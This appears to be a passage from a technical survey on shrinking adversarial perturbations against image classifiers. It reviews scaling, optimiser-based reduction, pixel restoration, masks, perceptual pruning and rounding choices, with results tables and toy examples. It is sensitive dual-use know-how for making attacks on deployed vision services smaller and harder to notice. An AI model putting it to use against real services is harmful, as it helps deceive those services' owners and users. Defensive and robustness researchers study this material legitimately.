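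Kim and colleagues check evenly spaced multiples of the perturbation and use the smallest that causes a misclassification. They do this to make better training examples, but the same method works for shrinking a finished perturbation. Checking 20 multiples and then running five rounds of binary search takes 25 queries and locates the first detected change of label to within 0.16% of the perturbation's length. The search can still miss a misclassified stretch that lies entirely between two neighbouring multiples.

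### Reducing the distance with an optimiser

Karli and colleagues developed a post-hoc method that can reduce either L2 or LPIPS distance. It treats the task as a constrained problem:

minimise distance(y, x) subject to label(y) ≠ label(x)

Here x is the original and y starts as the adversarial example. The method repeats three steps, up to ten times:

1. It checks the model's label for y. If this is the original label, the method stops and returns the last image it saved.
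2. Otherwise it saves y.
3. It changes y with one step of the Adam optimiser to reduce the distance from x.

The update uses only y, the original and a step size. The classifier is used only to determine when to stop, so the method needs no gradients and works for an attacker who sees only labels. It needs at most ten queries. However, it can't steer towards changes that preserve the wrong label, and it doesn't try a smaller step after the label flips back. Karlı (2022) notes in *Attack Independent Perceptual Improvement of Adversarial Examples* that the method can keep an example adversarial but can't make one.

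If the distance is L2, ordinary gradient descent would move y straight towards the original, which is the same as scaling. Adam instead adjusts the step for each value, so large and small changes shrink by about the same amount. With a step size of 0.0001, a change of 0.01 and a change of 0.001 both shrink by roughly 0.0001 per step. For FGSM, the result is still close to scaling because nearly all the changes are the same size.

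With LPIPS, the gradient comes from the network that computes the distance, and y can leave the straight line to the original. The attacker can run this network privately, so computing the gradient requires no extra queries to the model under attack.

The table shows results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The "L2 version" and "LPIPS version" of the method are named after the distance each one reduces.

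| Attack, network and success rate | LPIPS × 100: before | L2 version | LPIPS version | L2: before | L2 version | LPIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 60% | 7.42 | 7.06 | 6.46 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| I-FGSM, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 90% | 2.71 | 2.32 | 1.74 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 95% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
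| FGSM, photographs, ResNet-50, 60% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| I-FGSM, photographs, ResNet-50, 90% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| I-FGSM, photographs, Inception v3, 90% | 1.19 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.08 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| Carlini–Wagner, photographs, Inception v3, 100% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

In these tests on photographs, the L2 version reduces the L2 distance of I-FGSM examples by 29% to 49%. It also reduces LPIPS, which it doesn't optimise. It doesn't improve Carlini–Wagner examples, as expected if they already lie close to the boundary. The LPIPS version reduces LPIPS for all three attacks but hardly changes L2. Adding Karli and colleagues' variance weighting during the attack lowers LPIPS a little further in some cases, such as from 0.08 to 0.05 for FGSM on photographs with ResNet-50.

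The Carlini–Wagner figures for CIFAR-10 are doubtful because of the probable copying error mentioned earlier. The text of Karlı's thesis gives different results, with LPIPS × 100 falling from 0.54 to 0.33 and L2 from 0.18 to 0.17. In both versions, LPIPS falls by about 40% and L2 barely changes.

### How far ten small steps can go

The limit of ten steps may explain why the L2 gains on CIFAR-10 are so small. A rough calculation, which Karli and colleagues don't make, supports this. Ten Adam steps of 0.0001 move each brightness value by about 0.001. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the L2 distance can fall by at most about

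0.001 × √3072 = 0.055

As published, the algorithm saves the image before each step and never saves the result of the tenth, which lowers the limit to 0.050. The reported reductions for FGSM are close to these figures, however long the perturbation was at the start:

| FGSM success rate | L2 before | L2 after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
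| 50% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 1.14 | 1.09 | 0.05 |

If the decision boundary were what usually stopped the method, longer perturbations would probably have shrunk by more.

A further test in Karlı's thesis supports this. It applied the L2 version to FGSM examples made with budgets of 0.005 and 0.05. The L2 distance fell from 0.28 to 0.23 with the smaller budget and from 2.77 to 2.73 with the larger one. The sum of the absolute changes fell by 2.51 and 2.49 respectively, or about 0.0008 per brightness value in both cases.

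Scaling could have removed much more of the perturbation. The smaller budget fooled the network on 35% of the images and the larger one on 65%. FGSM uses the same direction at both budgets, so apart from clipping, the smaller perturbation is the larger one scaled to a tenth. If the larger budget also fooled the network on every image that the smaller one did, more than half of the successful larger perturbations would still work at a tenth of their length. A binary search over the scaling factor would find these reductions in a few queries. Neither the paper nor the thesis compares the method with scaling.

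The step limit matters less for the L2 version on photographs. A 299 by 299 pixel photograph has 268,203 values, so ten steps could reduce the L2 distance by about 0.52. Most of the reported reductions are well below that, so the method probably stopped at the boundary more often than at the step limit.

The LPIPS version uses steps of only 0.00001 on photographs, so ten steps move each value by about 0.0001, or a fortieth of a brightness level. Yet for I-FGSM on ResNet-50, LPIPS fell from 0.0040 to 0.0007, a reduction of more than 80%. No one could see changes this small, so this is another case of optimising a measure without a matching improvement for the viewer. The limits implied by the step sizes are approximate, and some reductions in L2 distance on Inception v3 slightly exceed them.

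Even before the perturbations in these tests were reduced, they were tiny. At a 60% success rate on ResNet-50, FGSM changed each value by about a quarter of a brightness level, so saving the image in an ordinary file, which rounds values to whole levels, would restore the original. The sample pictures in the paper use an FGSM budget of 12 levels, and ten steps of the L2 version could remove only about a quarter of a level from that. Unless Karli and colleagues used other settings for these pictures, any visible improvement must come from variance weighting.

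Adam can also change values that the attack had left almost untouched. In a CIFAR-10 test with I-FGSM, the L2 version reduced the average L2 distance from 1.26 to 1.22 but raised the number of changed values from 2,578 to 3,046. This is probably because Adam takes a nearly full step even when a value differs from the original only by a rounding error, and so overshoots. Overshooting may also be why L2 rises slightly in one row of the results table. The method saves the latest misclassified image even if it is farther from the original than the previous one. Keeping the closest image instead would prevent such increases without extra queries.

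### Damping colour noise and rerunning the attack

Aksoy and Temizel combine reshaping the noise with rerunning the attack. Their method converts the noise from red, green and blue to YUV, which separates brightness (Y) from colour (U and V). Each round has four steps:

1. It runs the attack and takes the resulting noise.
2. It multiplies the colour part of the noise by a factor α between 0 and 1.
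3. It fades all the noise towards the edges of the picture, on the assumption that the object is near the centre.
4. It adds the noise to the original and checks the label. If the image still fools the model, it saves the image if it is the closest so far and lowers the attack's strength for the next round.

Damping colour has a large effect when an attack moves the three channels in different directions. For example, an attack might raise red and blue by 0.05 and lower green by 0.05 at one pixel. These changes nearly cancel in brightness, so setting α = 0 leaves only a darkening of about 0.009 in each channel and reduces the L2 length at that pixel from 0.087 to 0.015. The altered image may no longer fool the model, so the attack may have to start at a higher strength. Aksoy and Temizel expect a net gain because they think noise in brightness harms the classifier more than noise in colour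 does.

They tested three attacks on 1,000 photographs, adjusting the strength for each image. MI-FGSM is the momentum attack from the earlier comparisons. The table shows the mean L2 distance before and after, using the best α for each combination.

| | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.30 → 3.36 (−22%) | 40.0 → 30.7 (−23%) | 40.8 → 24.0 (−41%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.229 → 0.178 (−22%) | 0.348 → 0.328 (−6%) | 8.09 → 7.14 (−12%) |
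| MI-FGSM | 0.601 → 0.459 (−24%) | 0.829 → 0.643 (−22%) | 0.386 → 0.285 (−26%) |

The reductions range from 5.88% to 41.27%, with an average of 22%. This average is somewhat higher than an attacker could expect from a fixed α, because α was chosen afterwards. With α = 0.2 throughout, the average would be about 18%, and FGSM on Inception v3 would get worse, at 4.62 instead of 4.30. With α = 1, which leaves colour alone and only fades the noise towards the edges, the average reduction is 12%, so just over half of the gain doesn't depend on colour.

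A large percentage reduction can still leave a visible perturbation. FGSM's distance of 30.7 on Inception-ResNet v2 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 15 brightness levels.

The method works with any attack whose strength can be adjusted, whether through the budget, as in FGSM and MI-FGSM, or the number of iterations, as in Carlini–Wagner. It isn't strictly post-hoc, because every round runs the attack again and needs the access to the model that the attack requires. Someone who has only a finished example can damp its colour and fade its edges once, but can't rerun the attack to get stronger noise if the label flips back.

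FGSM is an exception, because rerunning it only rescales the same noise. Someone with a finished FGSM example could reshape its noise once and then search for the smallest multiple that works, including multiples above 1. This would give almost the same result as rerunning FGSM, without computing gradients.

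## Removing or reshaping parts of a finished perturbation

Scaling shortens every part of a perturbation by the same proportion, although some parts usually do far more than others to fool the model. An attacker can instead treat the parts differently and compute

x″ = x + m ⊙ δ

Here m is a mask with one entry for each brightness value, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. An entry of 0 restores the original value, an entry of 1 keeps the change, and anything in between weakens it. Scaling is the special case where all the entries are equal.

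### Restoring redundant changes

Nguyen and colleagues judge redundancy one brightness value at a time: a change is redundant if restoring that value alone leaves the label the same. Their greedy algorithm looks for such changes by trial and error:

1. It lists the changed values from the top left of the image to the bottom right and divides the list into blocks.
2. It restores one block and checks the label. If the label changes, it undoes the step.
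3. After trying every block, it halves the block size and repeats the process with the values that still differ from the original.
4. It stops after a pass with blocks of a single value.

The blocks start at 6 values for handwritten digits and 60 for CIFAR-10 images. Large blocks save queries when much of the perturbation is redundant. The algorithm needs only labels. Every step it keeps lowers L0 and L2 without raising L∞.

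The four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections shows how this differs from scaling. After FGSM with a budget of 0.1, the score is −0.4. Restoring the first pixel raises the score by 0.5 and changes the label back to "cat", so the algorithm undoes that step. It then restores the second and third pixels, each of which adds only 0.1 to the score, but it has to keep the change to the fourth.

| Treatment of the FGSM perturbation | L0 | L2 | s afterwards |
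|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.200 | −0.40 |
| Scaling to the boundary | 4 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Restoring pixels, first to last | 2 | 0.141 | −0.20 |
| Restoring pixels, last to first | 3 | 0.173 | −0.10 |
| Restoring first to last, then scaling | 2 | 0.106 | 0 |

Restoring pixels improves the direction of the perturbation, which scaling can't do. It still leaves some overshoot because the remaining changes keep their full size. Using both methods brings the perturbation's length within 6% of the shortest possible, 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues don't scale the result, although doing so would take only a few more queries.

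The table also shows that order matters. Going from last to first, the algorithm restores the influential fourth pixel and then has too little margin left to restore the second or third. Position in the image is therefore a poor guide to which pixels to restore first. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack uses a better one. It estimates how much each pixel's change contributes by multiplying the change by the gradient at that pixel. The attack then fixes the pixels that contribute least at their original values, reruns the L2 attack on the others from where it left off, and repeats this until the L2 attack can no longer fool the model.

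*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise attack, which restores values in almost the same way as the greedy algorithm, although Nguyen and colleagues write that they know of no similar work on improving finished examples. The attack starts from an image with enough random black and white pixels to fool the model, and goes over these pixels repeatedly until it can't reset any more while still fooling the model. Repeated passes can help because some changes work against the attack, and removing one of them can make it possible to remove others. The greedy algorithm makes only one pass with single values.

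An attacker can sometimes remove unnecessary changes without querying the model. Schott and colleagues tested some classifiers that begin by turning each pixel black if its brightness is below 0.5 and white otherwise. If an attack raises a black pixel to 0.3, the classifier still receives black, so the attacker can undo the change. If the attack raises it to 0.9, the attacker can lower it to 0.5 and the classifier will still receive white. Schott and colleagues apply this correction to all adversarial examples for these classifiers.

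### Predicting which changes to restore

The greedy algorithm is slow because it checks the label after every step. If every value in an image had changed and the algorithm could restore none of them, it would need about 1,200 checks for a digit and 4,900 for a CIFAR-10 image. With the same block sizes, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels could take about 240,000 checks.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder that takes the adversarial example and estimates, for each brightness value, the probability that its change is redundant. The method restores every value whose probability exceeds a threshold, then checks the label once. If the label has changed, the method raises the threshold so that it restores fewer values. The greedy algorithm then removes what it can of the remaining changes.

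The training data comes from restoring each value separately and recording whether the label stays the same. These records can mislead when the method restores many values together. Suppose a classifier is wrong whenever the changes to two pixels add up to more than 0.3, and an attack has brightened each pixel by 0.4. Restoring either pixel alone leaves a total of 0.4, so the classifier is still wrong and each change looks redundant, but restoring both makes the classifier right again.

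The problem gets worse the further a perturbation goes past the decision boundary. When it goes far past, undoing any single change has little effect, so nearly all the training records are labelled "redundant". This may be why the method needs such high thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues use 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99 and average the results.

They tested the method on two classifiers, using attacks that made LeNet-5 label MNIST 9s as 4s and AlexNet label CIFAR-10 trucks as horses. One of the three attacks, ATN, uses a trained network to produce adversarial examples in a single pass. For each combination of attack and classifier, they trained an autoencoder on about 6,000 examples and tested it on about 1,000 others. In the table, "both" means the autoencoder followed by the greedy algorithm.

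| Attack and dataset | L0 reduction: both | Greedy only | L2 reduction: both | Greedy only | Seconds: both | Greedy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, MNIST | 82.6% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 14.2 | 80.3 |
| L-BFGS, MNIST | 82.4% | 82.3% | 68.0% | 72.8% | 28.8 | 98.3 |
| ATN, MNIST | 95.2% | 94.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 21.5 | 120.2 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 84.9% | 81.1% | 79.3% | 32.8 | 250.8 |
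| L-BFGS, CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 87.1% | 63.8% | 66.5% | 49.6 | 261.1 |
| ATN, CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 88.7% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 65.5 | 254.5 |

The full method reduces L0 by 82% to 95% and L2 by 60% to 81%. (The paper's abstract gives 56% as the lower end for L2, but that figure belongs to the greedy algorithm.) The full method beats the greedy algorithm in 8 of the 12 comparisons, mostly by small margins, so nearly all of the reduction is possible without the autoencoder. The autoencoder mainly increases speed, by a factor of about 3 to 8.

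These times exclude training. Checking every change in 6,000 examples takes at least as many queries as running the greedy algorithm on about 4,000 examples, and the training takes additional time. The autoencoder is therefore worth training only for someone with thousands of examples from the same attack to reduce. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether one autoencoder works for other classes, attacks or classifiers.

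The results are percentages, so they don't show how long the perturbations were before or after. Large percentages are easiest to achieve with attacks that overshoot the boundary. Nguyen and colleagues left the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which usually end close to the boundary, to future work. They also didn't test large photographs or ask people to rate the images.

Human ratings would matter here, because restoring some pixels to their original values can make the remaining changes easier to see. When every pixel in the toy image is 0.05 brighter than in the original, restoring the two middle pixels reduces the L2 distance from 0.10 to 0.07 but also lowers SSIM from 0.994 to 0.970, because the even tint becomes a pattern.

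### Masks that require a new attack

Some papers describe much of a perturbation as redundant in a looser sense, meaning that the attack could have succeeded without changing those pixels if it had changed the others differently. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) divide each photograph into squares of 13 by 13 pixels. They remove the perturbation from one square at a time and add the resulting rise in the correct class's logit to the fall in the target class's logit to get the square's sensitivity score. They then discard the lowest-scoring squares, which together account for up to 30% of the total score, and run the attack again on the remaining squares.

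The table gives their averages for 5,000 photographs and a ResNet classifier.

| Attack | Changed values: before | After | L2: before | After | L∞: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Elastic net | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.234 | 0.096 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack at first changed almost every value, but it still succeeded on every image with 92% fewer changes and an L2 distance only 4% larger, so most of the original changes must have been tiny. Xu and colleagues also found that the size of the perturbation in a square predicted the square's sensitivity fairly well for this attack, but much less well for I-FGSM, which changes every pixel by similar amounts. Someone trimming a finished Carlini–Wagner example could therefore start with the smallest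 changes, but for I-FGSM they would have to query the model.

A finished example might no longer fool the model after the same cut, because discarding 30% of the total score is a large loss for a perturbation that ends just past the decision boundary. Xu and colleagues reran the attack on the remaining pixels to make up for this loss. After the second run, I-FGSM's largest change was twice as big, and the attack succeeded on 96.7% of the photographs.

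*Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler mask that doesn't require sensitivity scores. Every step of an iterative attack is multiplied by a mask that is 1 inside a region chosen in advance and 0 outside it. The table covers masks that select about 17% of the pixels, and examples made for one network that also fool another.

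| Where the attack may change pixels | ResNet-50 to AlexNet: L2 | L∞ | AlexNet to VGG-16: L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 6.79 | 0.07 | 7.35 | 0.07 |
| Square in the centre | 3.54 | 0.09 | 6.55 | 0.15 |
| Random pixels | 4.59 | 0.10 | 8.11 | 0.15 |
| Frame around the edge | 4.77 | 0.13 | 9.86 | 0.18 |

The centre works best in both cases, which supports Aksoy and Temizel's decision to fade noise towards the edges. The reductions in L2 are less certain, because the averages include only examples that still transferred. With masks of this size, about half of the ResNet-50 examples no longer fooled AlexNet, and those may have needed the largest changes.

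### Pruning noise where people would notice it

The greedy algorithm does not account for how visible each change is. *Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (He, Lan and colleagues, 2022) combines a mask with a removal step that starts where noise is easiest to see. The "layers" in the title are two stages of processing.

In the first stage, a neural network predicts a mask with values between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the PGD noise by this mask. The researchers train the network to keep the attack successful while raising SSIM, so it learns to weaken noise where noise lowers SSIM most.

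The second stage removes all the noise from some blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. It ranks the blocks by how much their noise lowers SSIM, which puts smooth areas such as sky ahead of textured ones. A binary search then finds how many blocks it can clear, starting from the top of the ranking, before the model gives the correct label. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 3,136 blocks, so the search takes at most 12 queries. That is far fewer than the greedy algorithm needs, but the search can't leave the noise in an important block and go on to clear the next. It also assumes that the label changes only once as more blocks are cleared, much as a binary search over scaling factors does.

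He and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 photographs. The results below are for a ResNet-34 trained to resist attack, with a PGD budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255.

| Version | SSIM |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.78 |
| With the learned mask | 0.82 |
| With the mask, then clearing blocks in random order | 0.89 |
| With the mask, then clearing blocks by position | 0.91 |
| With the mask, then clearing blocks by their effect on SSIM | 0.94 |

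The mask adds 0.04, clearing blocks in random order adds 0.07, and using a good order adds another 0.05. The largest single gain therefore comes from removing surplus noise, wherever it is. The mask lowers the success rate from 91% to 89%. The second stage doesn't lower it further because it keeps only images that still fool the model.

The starting budget hardly affects the final image quality. When He and colleagues doubled it to 0.1, the success rate rose from 89% to 97%, while SSIM fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. An attacker can therefore start with a strong attack and let the second stage remove the excess. With PGD alone, SSIM would have dropped to 0.66. But this comparison makes PGD look worse than necessary because it applies the full budget to every image, and a budget of 0.03 was already enough to fool the model on 75% of them. A line search for the smallest successful budget on each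 image would have been fairer.

Evaluating with SSIM also favours a method that trains its mask on SSIM and ranks blocks by it. He and colleagues also measured colour difference, which the method doesn't optimise. On the same classifier, at a 95% success rate, their images had less than a quarter of the colour difference of PerC-C&W, the colour-based attack by Zhao and colleagues. At 85%, the gap was only 8%, so PerC-C&W's settings at the higher rate may explain much of the larger gap. The study included no human viewers.

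### How rounding can undo an attack

Ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels, but much of the research on attacks ignores this. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 recent conference papers on adversarial examples and found only three that clearly worked with whole levels. They argue that an attacker with a private copy of a model can feed it any numbers, but must upload an ordinary image file to fool the real service. Even a service that could accept fractions could block most published attacks by rejecting images that contain them.

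In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found that rounding can degrade adversarial examples much more than Carlini and Wagner had expected, which was only slightly. They compared the success rates of 20 open-source attack tools before and after rounding. Rounding reduced the success rates of 14 tools, by more than 50 percentage points for eight of them, and in some cases from 100% to 10%. Adjusting the settings solved the problem only for FGSM and didn't help at all for ten of the 14 tools.

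The problem gets worse as attacks improve. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) points out that recent perturbations are small enough for rounding to alter them substantially. The effect is clearest with FGSM, where rounding erases the whole perturbation if the budget is below half a level and increases every change to a full level if the budget is between half a level and one. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that rounding shortens randomly oriented perturbations with a root-mean-square size below about 0.28 levels and lengthens larger ones.

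Larger perturbations can also fail if they end very close to the decision boundary, because small rounding errors may push the image back across it. Bonnet and colleagues show eight examples made with an L2 version of PGD, four for a standard ResNet-50 and four for one trained to resist attack. Ordinary rounding restored the correct label in seven of them, including three with a root-mean-square change of 7 to 12 levels.

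### Choosing which way to round

Bonnet and colleagues treat rounding as a choice. Each fractional change u can go up or down to a whole level. Rounding every change towards zero gives the shortest perturbation but may undo the attack, while rounding each one in the direction that helps the attack makes the perturbation longer than necessary. Their method weighs the two by choosing, for each value, the rounding error q that minimises

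(u + q)² + λ · g · q

The first term is the squared size of the rounded change. In the second, g is the gradient of the correct class's lead over the wrong one, so the term is negative when the rounding error pushes the prediction towards the wrong label. When λ is zero, every change rounds towards zero. As λ grows, more values round in the direction that helps the attack, starting with those that have the most influence relative to the length they add. The method ranks the values by the λ at which they switch, then runs a binary search for the smallest λ that fools the model. This takes one gradient computation and at most 18 forward passes per photograph.

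Suppose the four-pixel classifier keeps its weights (5, 1, 1 and 3), but we measure changes in brightness levels, and the label changes once the score has fallen by more than 2.4. FGSM with a budget of a quarter of a level is just strong enough to change the label.

| Version | Changes, in levels | L2, in levels | Fall in score | Fools the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, before rounding | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | yes |
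| Rounded to the nearest level | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| All rounded away from zero | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2.0 | 10 | yes |
| Rounded by Bonnet and colleagues' method | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 5 | yes |

The method restores three pixels and strengthens the change to the most influential one. The greedy algorithm never makes a remaining change larger. However, the attacker needs gradients to use this method, but only labels to use the greedy algorithm.

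On 1,000 photographs, the method nearly matched the success rate of the unrounded attacks at each perturbation size, and it improved FGSM. On an ordinary ResNet-50, FGSM needed a budget of more than one level to reach a 90% success rate, but after the rounding step it passed 90% with a root-mean-square change of half a level. Once all the images had whole levels, FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack differed very little on an ordinary network.

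The method kept every image in the eight examples adversarial. For the ordinary network, its perturbations were larger than those that ordinary rounding had made ineffective, with a root-mean-square size of 0.32 to 0.51 levels rather than 0.23 to 0.33. For the robust network, they were 2% to 4% smaller.

Bonnet and colleagues also built the step into DDN, which normally rounds to the nearest level after each iteration. Running DDN without rounding and applying their method once at the end worked better than DDN's usual rounding. Applying a version of their method at every iteration worked best, because later iterations can correct for earlier rounding.

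A defender can use rounding too, with far fewer than 256 levels. *Dithering Defense* (2026) combines coarse rounding with dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. Using three levels restored the correct label in all six examples, with more than 83% confidence. With six levels, the wrong class often scored higher than the correct one, which kept some probability. With 20 levels, the perturbations still worked. Each step is then about 13 ordinary levels wide, so plain rounding would erase most small changes. Dithering probably lets them through because it preserves the average brightness of each small area.

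## How shrinking an existing example differs from generating a new one

Shrinking weakens or removes changes that an attack has already made, whereas a new attack can make different ones. Shrinking easily corrects a perturbation that goes too far past the decision boundary, but it usually only partly corrects one that goes in a poor direction.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier takes two input values and gives the original input a score of 5 for the correct class. The label changes when this score falls to 0. The gradient of the score is (3, 1), so lowering the first value by 1 reduces the score by 3, and lowering the second by 1 reduces it by 1. An attack lowers both values by 2.

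| Treatment | Perturbation | L2 length | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −2) | 2.83 | −3 |
| Scaling | (−1.25, −1.25) | 1.77 | 0 |
| Restoring the second value | (−2, 0) | 2.00 | −1 |
| Restoring the second value, then scaling | (−1.67, 0) | 1.67 | 0 |
| Shortest possible | (−1.5, −0.5) | 1.58 | 0 |

The order matters because removing weak changes and scaling both reduce the margin by which the perturbation fools the classifier. The full perturbation has a margin of 3 points, and restoring the second value uses only 2 of them. Scaling first uses all 3, so restoring either value afterward would make the classifier correct again. It is therefore better to remove weak changes before scaling.

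On a linear classifier, scaling shortens a perturbation to the minimum length divided by cos θ, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction in which the score falls fastest. For (−2, −2), θ is 27°, so the scaled perturbation is 12% longer than the minimum. Scaling can't remove this excess because it doesn't change θ, but restoring the second value reduces θ to 18° and the excess to 5%.

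A mask could reach the minimum here by keeping 75% of the first change and 25% of the second. Finding those weights takes either the gradient or many label checks. For some perturbations, no mask can reach the minimum. If the attack had produced (−0.5, −4), removing either change would restore the correct label, and scaling would give a length of 3.66. Even the best mask would give 3.54, more than twice the minimum, because a mask can't enlarge the change to the first value. DeepFool's formula gives the minimum, 1.58, in one step from the original, without an adversarial example to start from.

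### What each approach needs and what it can reach

The costs in the table are for a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10.

| | Shrinking a finished example | Running a minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the original, its adversarial example and the model's labels | the original and access to the model |
| Gradients | not needed for scaling or restoring values | needed by DeepFool, DDN and FMN; label-only attacks estimate a direction instead |
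| Cost | about 10 queries for scaling, up to about 4,900 for restoring values | 200 queries for a short DDN run, thousands for HopSkipJump |
| Effect of the starting point | strong, because the result keeps only changes from the finished example | weaker, although the search can stop at a local minimum |
| Wrong label | never lost, because the method can return the example it received | not guaranteed, because the attack can fail |
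| Smallest possible result | the best weakened version of the existing changes | the nearest adversarial example, if the search finds it |

Shrinking an existing example adds computation to that of the original attack. With FGSM the total is still small, because one gradient and ten label checks take far less computation than a DDN run. But restoring values one block at a time can take more computation than running DDN from the beginning.

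Shrinking methods also differ in which wrong labels they accept. Nguyen and colleagues require the example to keep the label the attack gave it, while Karli and colleagues accept any label except the original. Suppose an attack turns "truck" into "horse", but as the perturbation shrinks, the output changes to "car" at 70% of the full length and back to "truck" at 40%. A method that keeps "horse" must stop at 70%, but one that accepts any error can go down to 40%. The stricter rule suits an attacker who wants a particular label. The second stage of the certificate-guided attack by Cullen and colleagues also keeps the label of the first adversarial example it finds. They consider this a limitation because the attack can miss a closer example with another wrong label.

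### A one-step attack with the best possible length

A result from the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues shows how much a fixed direction can cost on real networks. The benchmark includes FGM, the L2 counterpart of FGSM, which takes a single step of length ε along the gradient g of the loss:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

For a linear classifier, this is the best direction under L2, and a line search over ε would find the shortest perturbation exactly. On five CIFAR-10 networks, FGM with a line search had an average optimality score of 37.9% (25.6% to 45.6% on individual networks), compared with 92.9% for DDN. Failed attacks don't explain the low scores, because FGM succeeded on 97.6% of images overall and on every image for the network where it scored lowest.

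The line search is almost the same as post-hoc scaling because FGM, like FGSM, perturbs the input in the same direction at every ε. But the search can also increase ε if the first attempt fails, while post-hoc scaling starts from a successful adversarial example.

FGM with the search made an average of 41 forward and 20 backward passes per image. All the backward passes for an image computed the same gradient, so post-hoc scaling could skip them. FGM took about a tenth as long as DDN.

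APGD scored 92.9% with the same line search, so the search can't be what limits FGM. APGD looks for a new direction at every budget, while FGM follows the gradient at the original input. That gradient is a poor guide because the network's response changes as the input moves away from the original. Scaling should work better on examples from iterative attacks, whose directions are usually better. FGM's score of 37.9% compares areas under accuracy curves, not average lengths, so it doesn't mean that FGM's perturbations are 2.6 times too long.

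### Methods that do some of both

Several methods start from a misclassified image or reuse an attack's output, but also look for new changes. To distinguish these from methods that only shrink an existing example, it helps to check whether the method can add a change that the example doesn't already contain.

| Method | Starts from | Can add new changes | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
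| Rerunning FGSM at lower strength | the original | no | gradients, or only labels if the first example is available |
| Rerunning PGD at lower strength | the original | yes | gradients |
| HopSkipJump | any misclassified image | yes | labels |
| FMN started from an adversarial example | a misclassified image | yes | gradients |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 attack | the result of an L2 attack | yes | gradients |
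| Second stage of the certificate-guided attack | a misclassified image | no | vote shares |

Aksoy and Temizel rerun the attack at decreasing strength, which can be slow. For FGSM they start at a strength of 10 and lower it in steps of 0.025, so a single image could take up to 400 runs. A binary search would reach the same precision in nine runs. Karli and colleagues present their post-hoc method as an improvement because it directly reduces the distance to the original image. But because it doesn't rerun the attack, it can't find better noise in a later run.

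HopSkipJump normally starts from noise or another photograph, but an attacker could start it from an existing adversarial example instead. On the linear classifier, starting from (−2, −2), its first binary search shortens the perturbation to 1.77, the same length that scaling gives. If its direction estimates were exact, the next three rounds would reduce the length to 1.62, 1.60 and 1.59. Even the first of these rounds would give a shorter perturbation than restoring the second value and then scaling. On a real network, each direction estimate takes at least 100 queries.

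The L0 attack by Carlini and Wagner removes changes too, but it reruns the L2 attack after each removal, so the remaining changes can grow to make up for the lost ones. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as minimal but possibly not the smallest, since a different set might contain fewer. JSMA, an earlier attack, starts with an empty set and adds pixels instead.

Some attacks need a misclassified image to start from. One of them, BB, follows the decision boundary from that image towards the original. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, one library's L2 version of BB succeeded on only 5.4% of images for the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which is about the share this network misclassifies without any attack. It averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it apparently almost never found a starting image. A fast attack such as FGSM could have supplied one.

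### Whether improvement was a new phase

Nguyen and colleagues present their method as a second phase that can follow any attack. They say they know of no similar work, and they also make the weaker claim that most research doesn't treat improvement as an independent phase.

Earlier papers contradict the stronger claim. The Pointwise attack already restored values one at a time in 2018. In 2019, Aksoy and Temizel proposed an enhancement for different types of attack, although the enhancement has to rerun the attack.

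*Curls & Whey* (2019) introduced an attack that finds an adversarial example in one stage, "Curls", and reduces its perturbation in a separate stage, "Whey". *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes Whey as squeezing examples as close as possible to the boundary to remove excess perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues have the same aim. In the *Curls & Whey* tests, the full attack ended at distances of about 1 to 10, compared with about 31 for the Boundary Attack and 40 for Pointwise. These figures combine the two stages, so they don't show how much Whey contributed.

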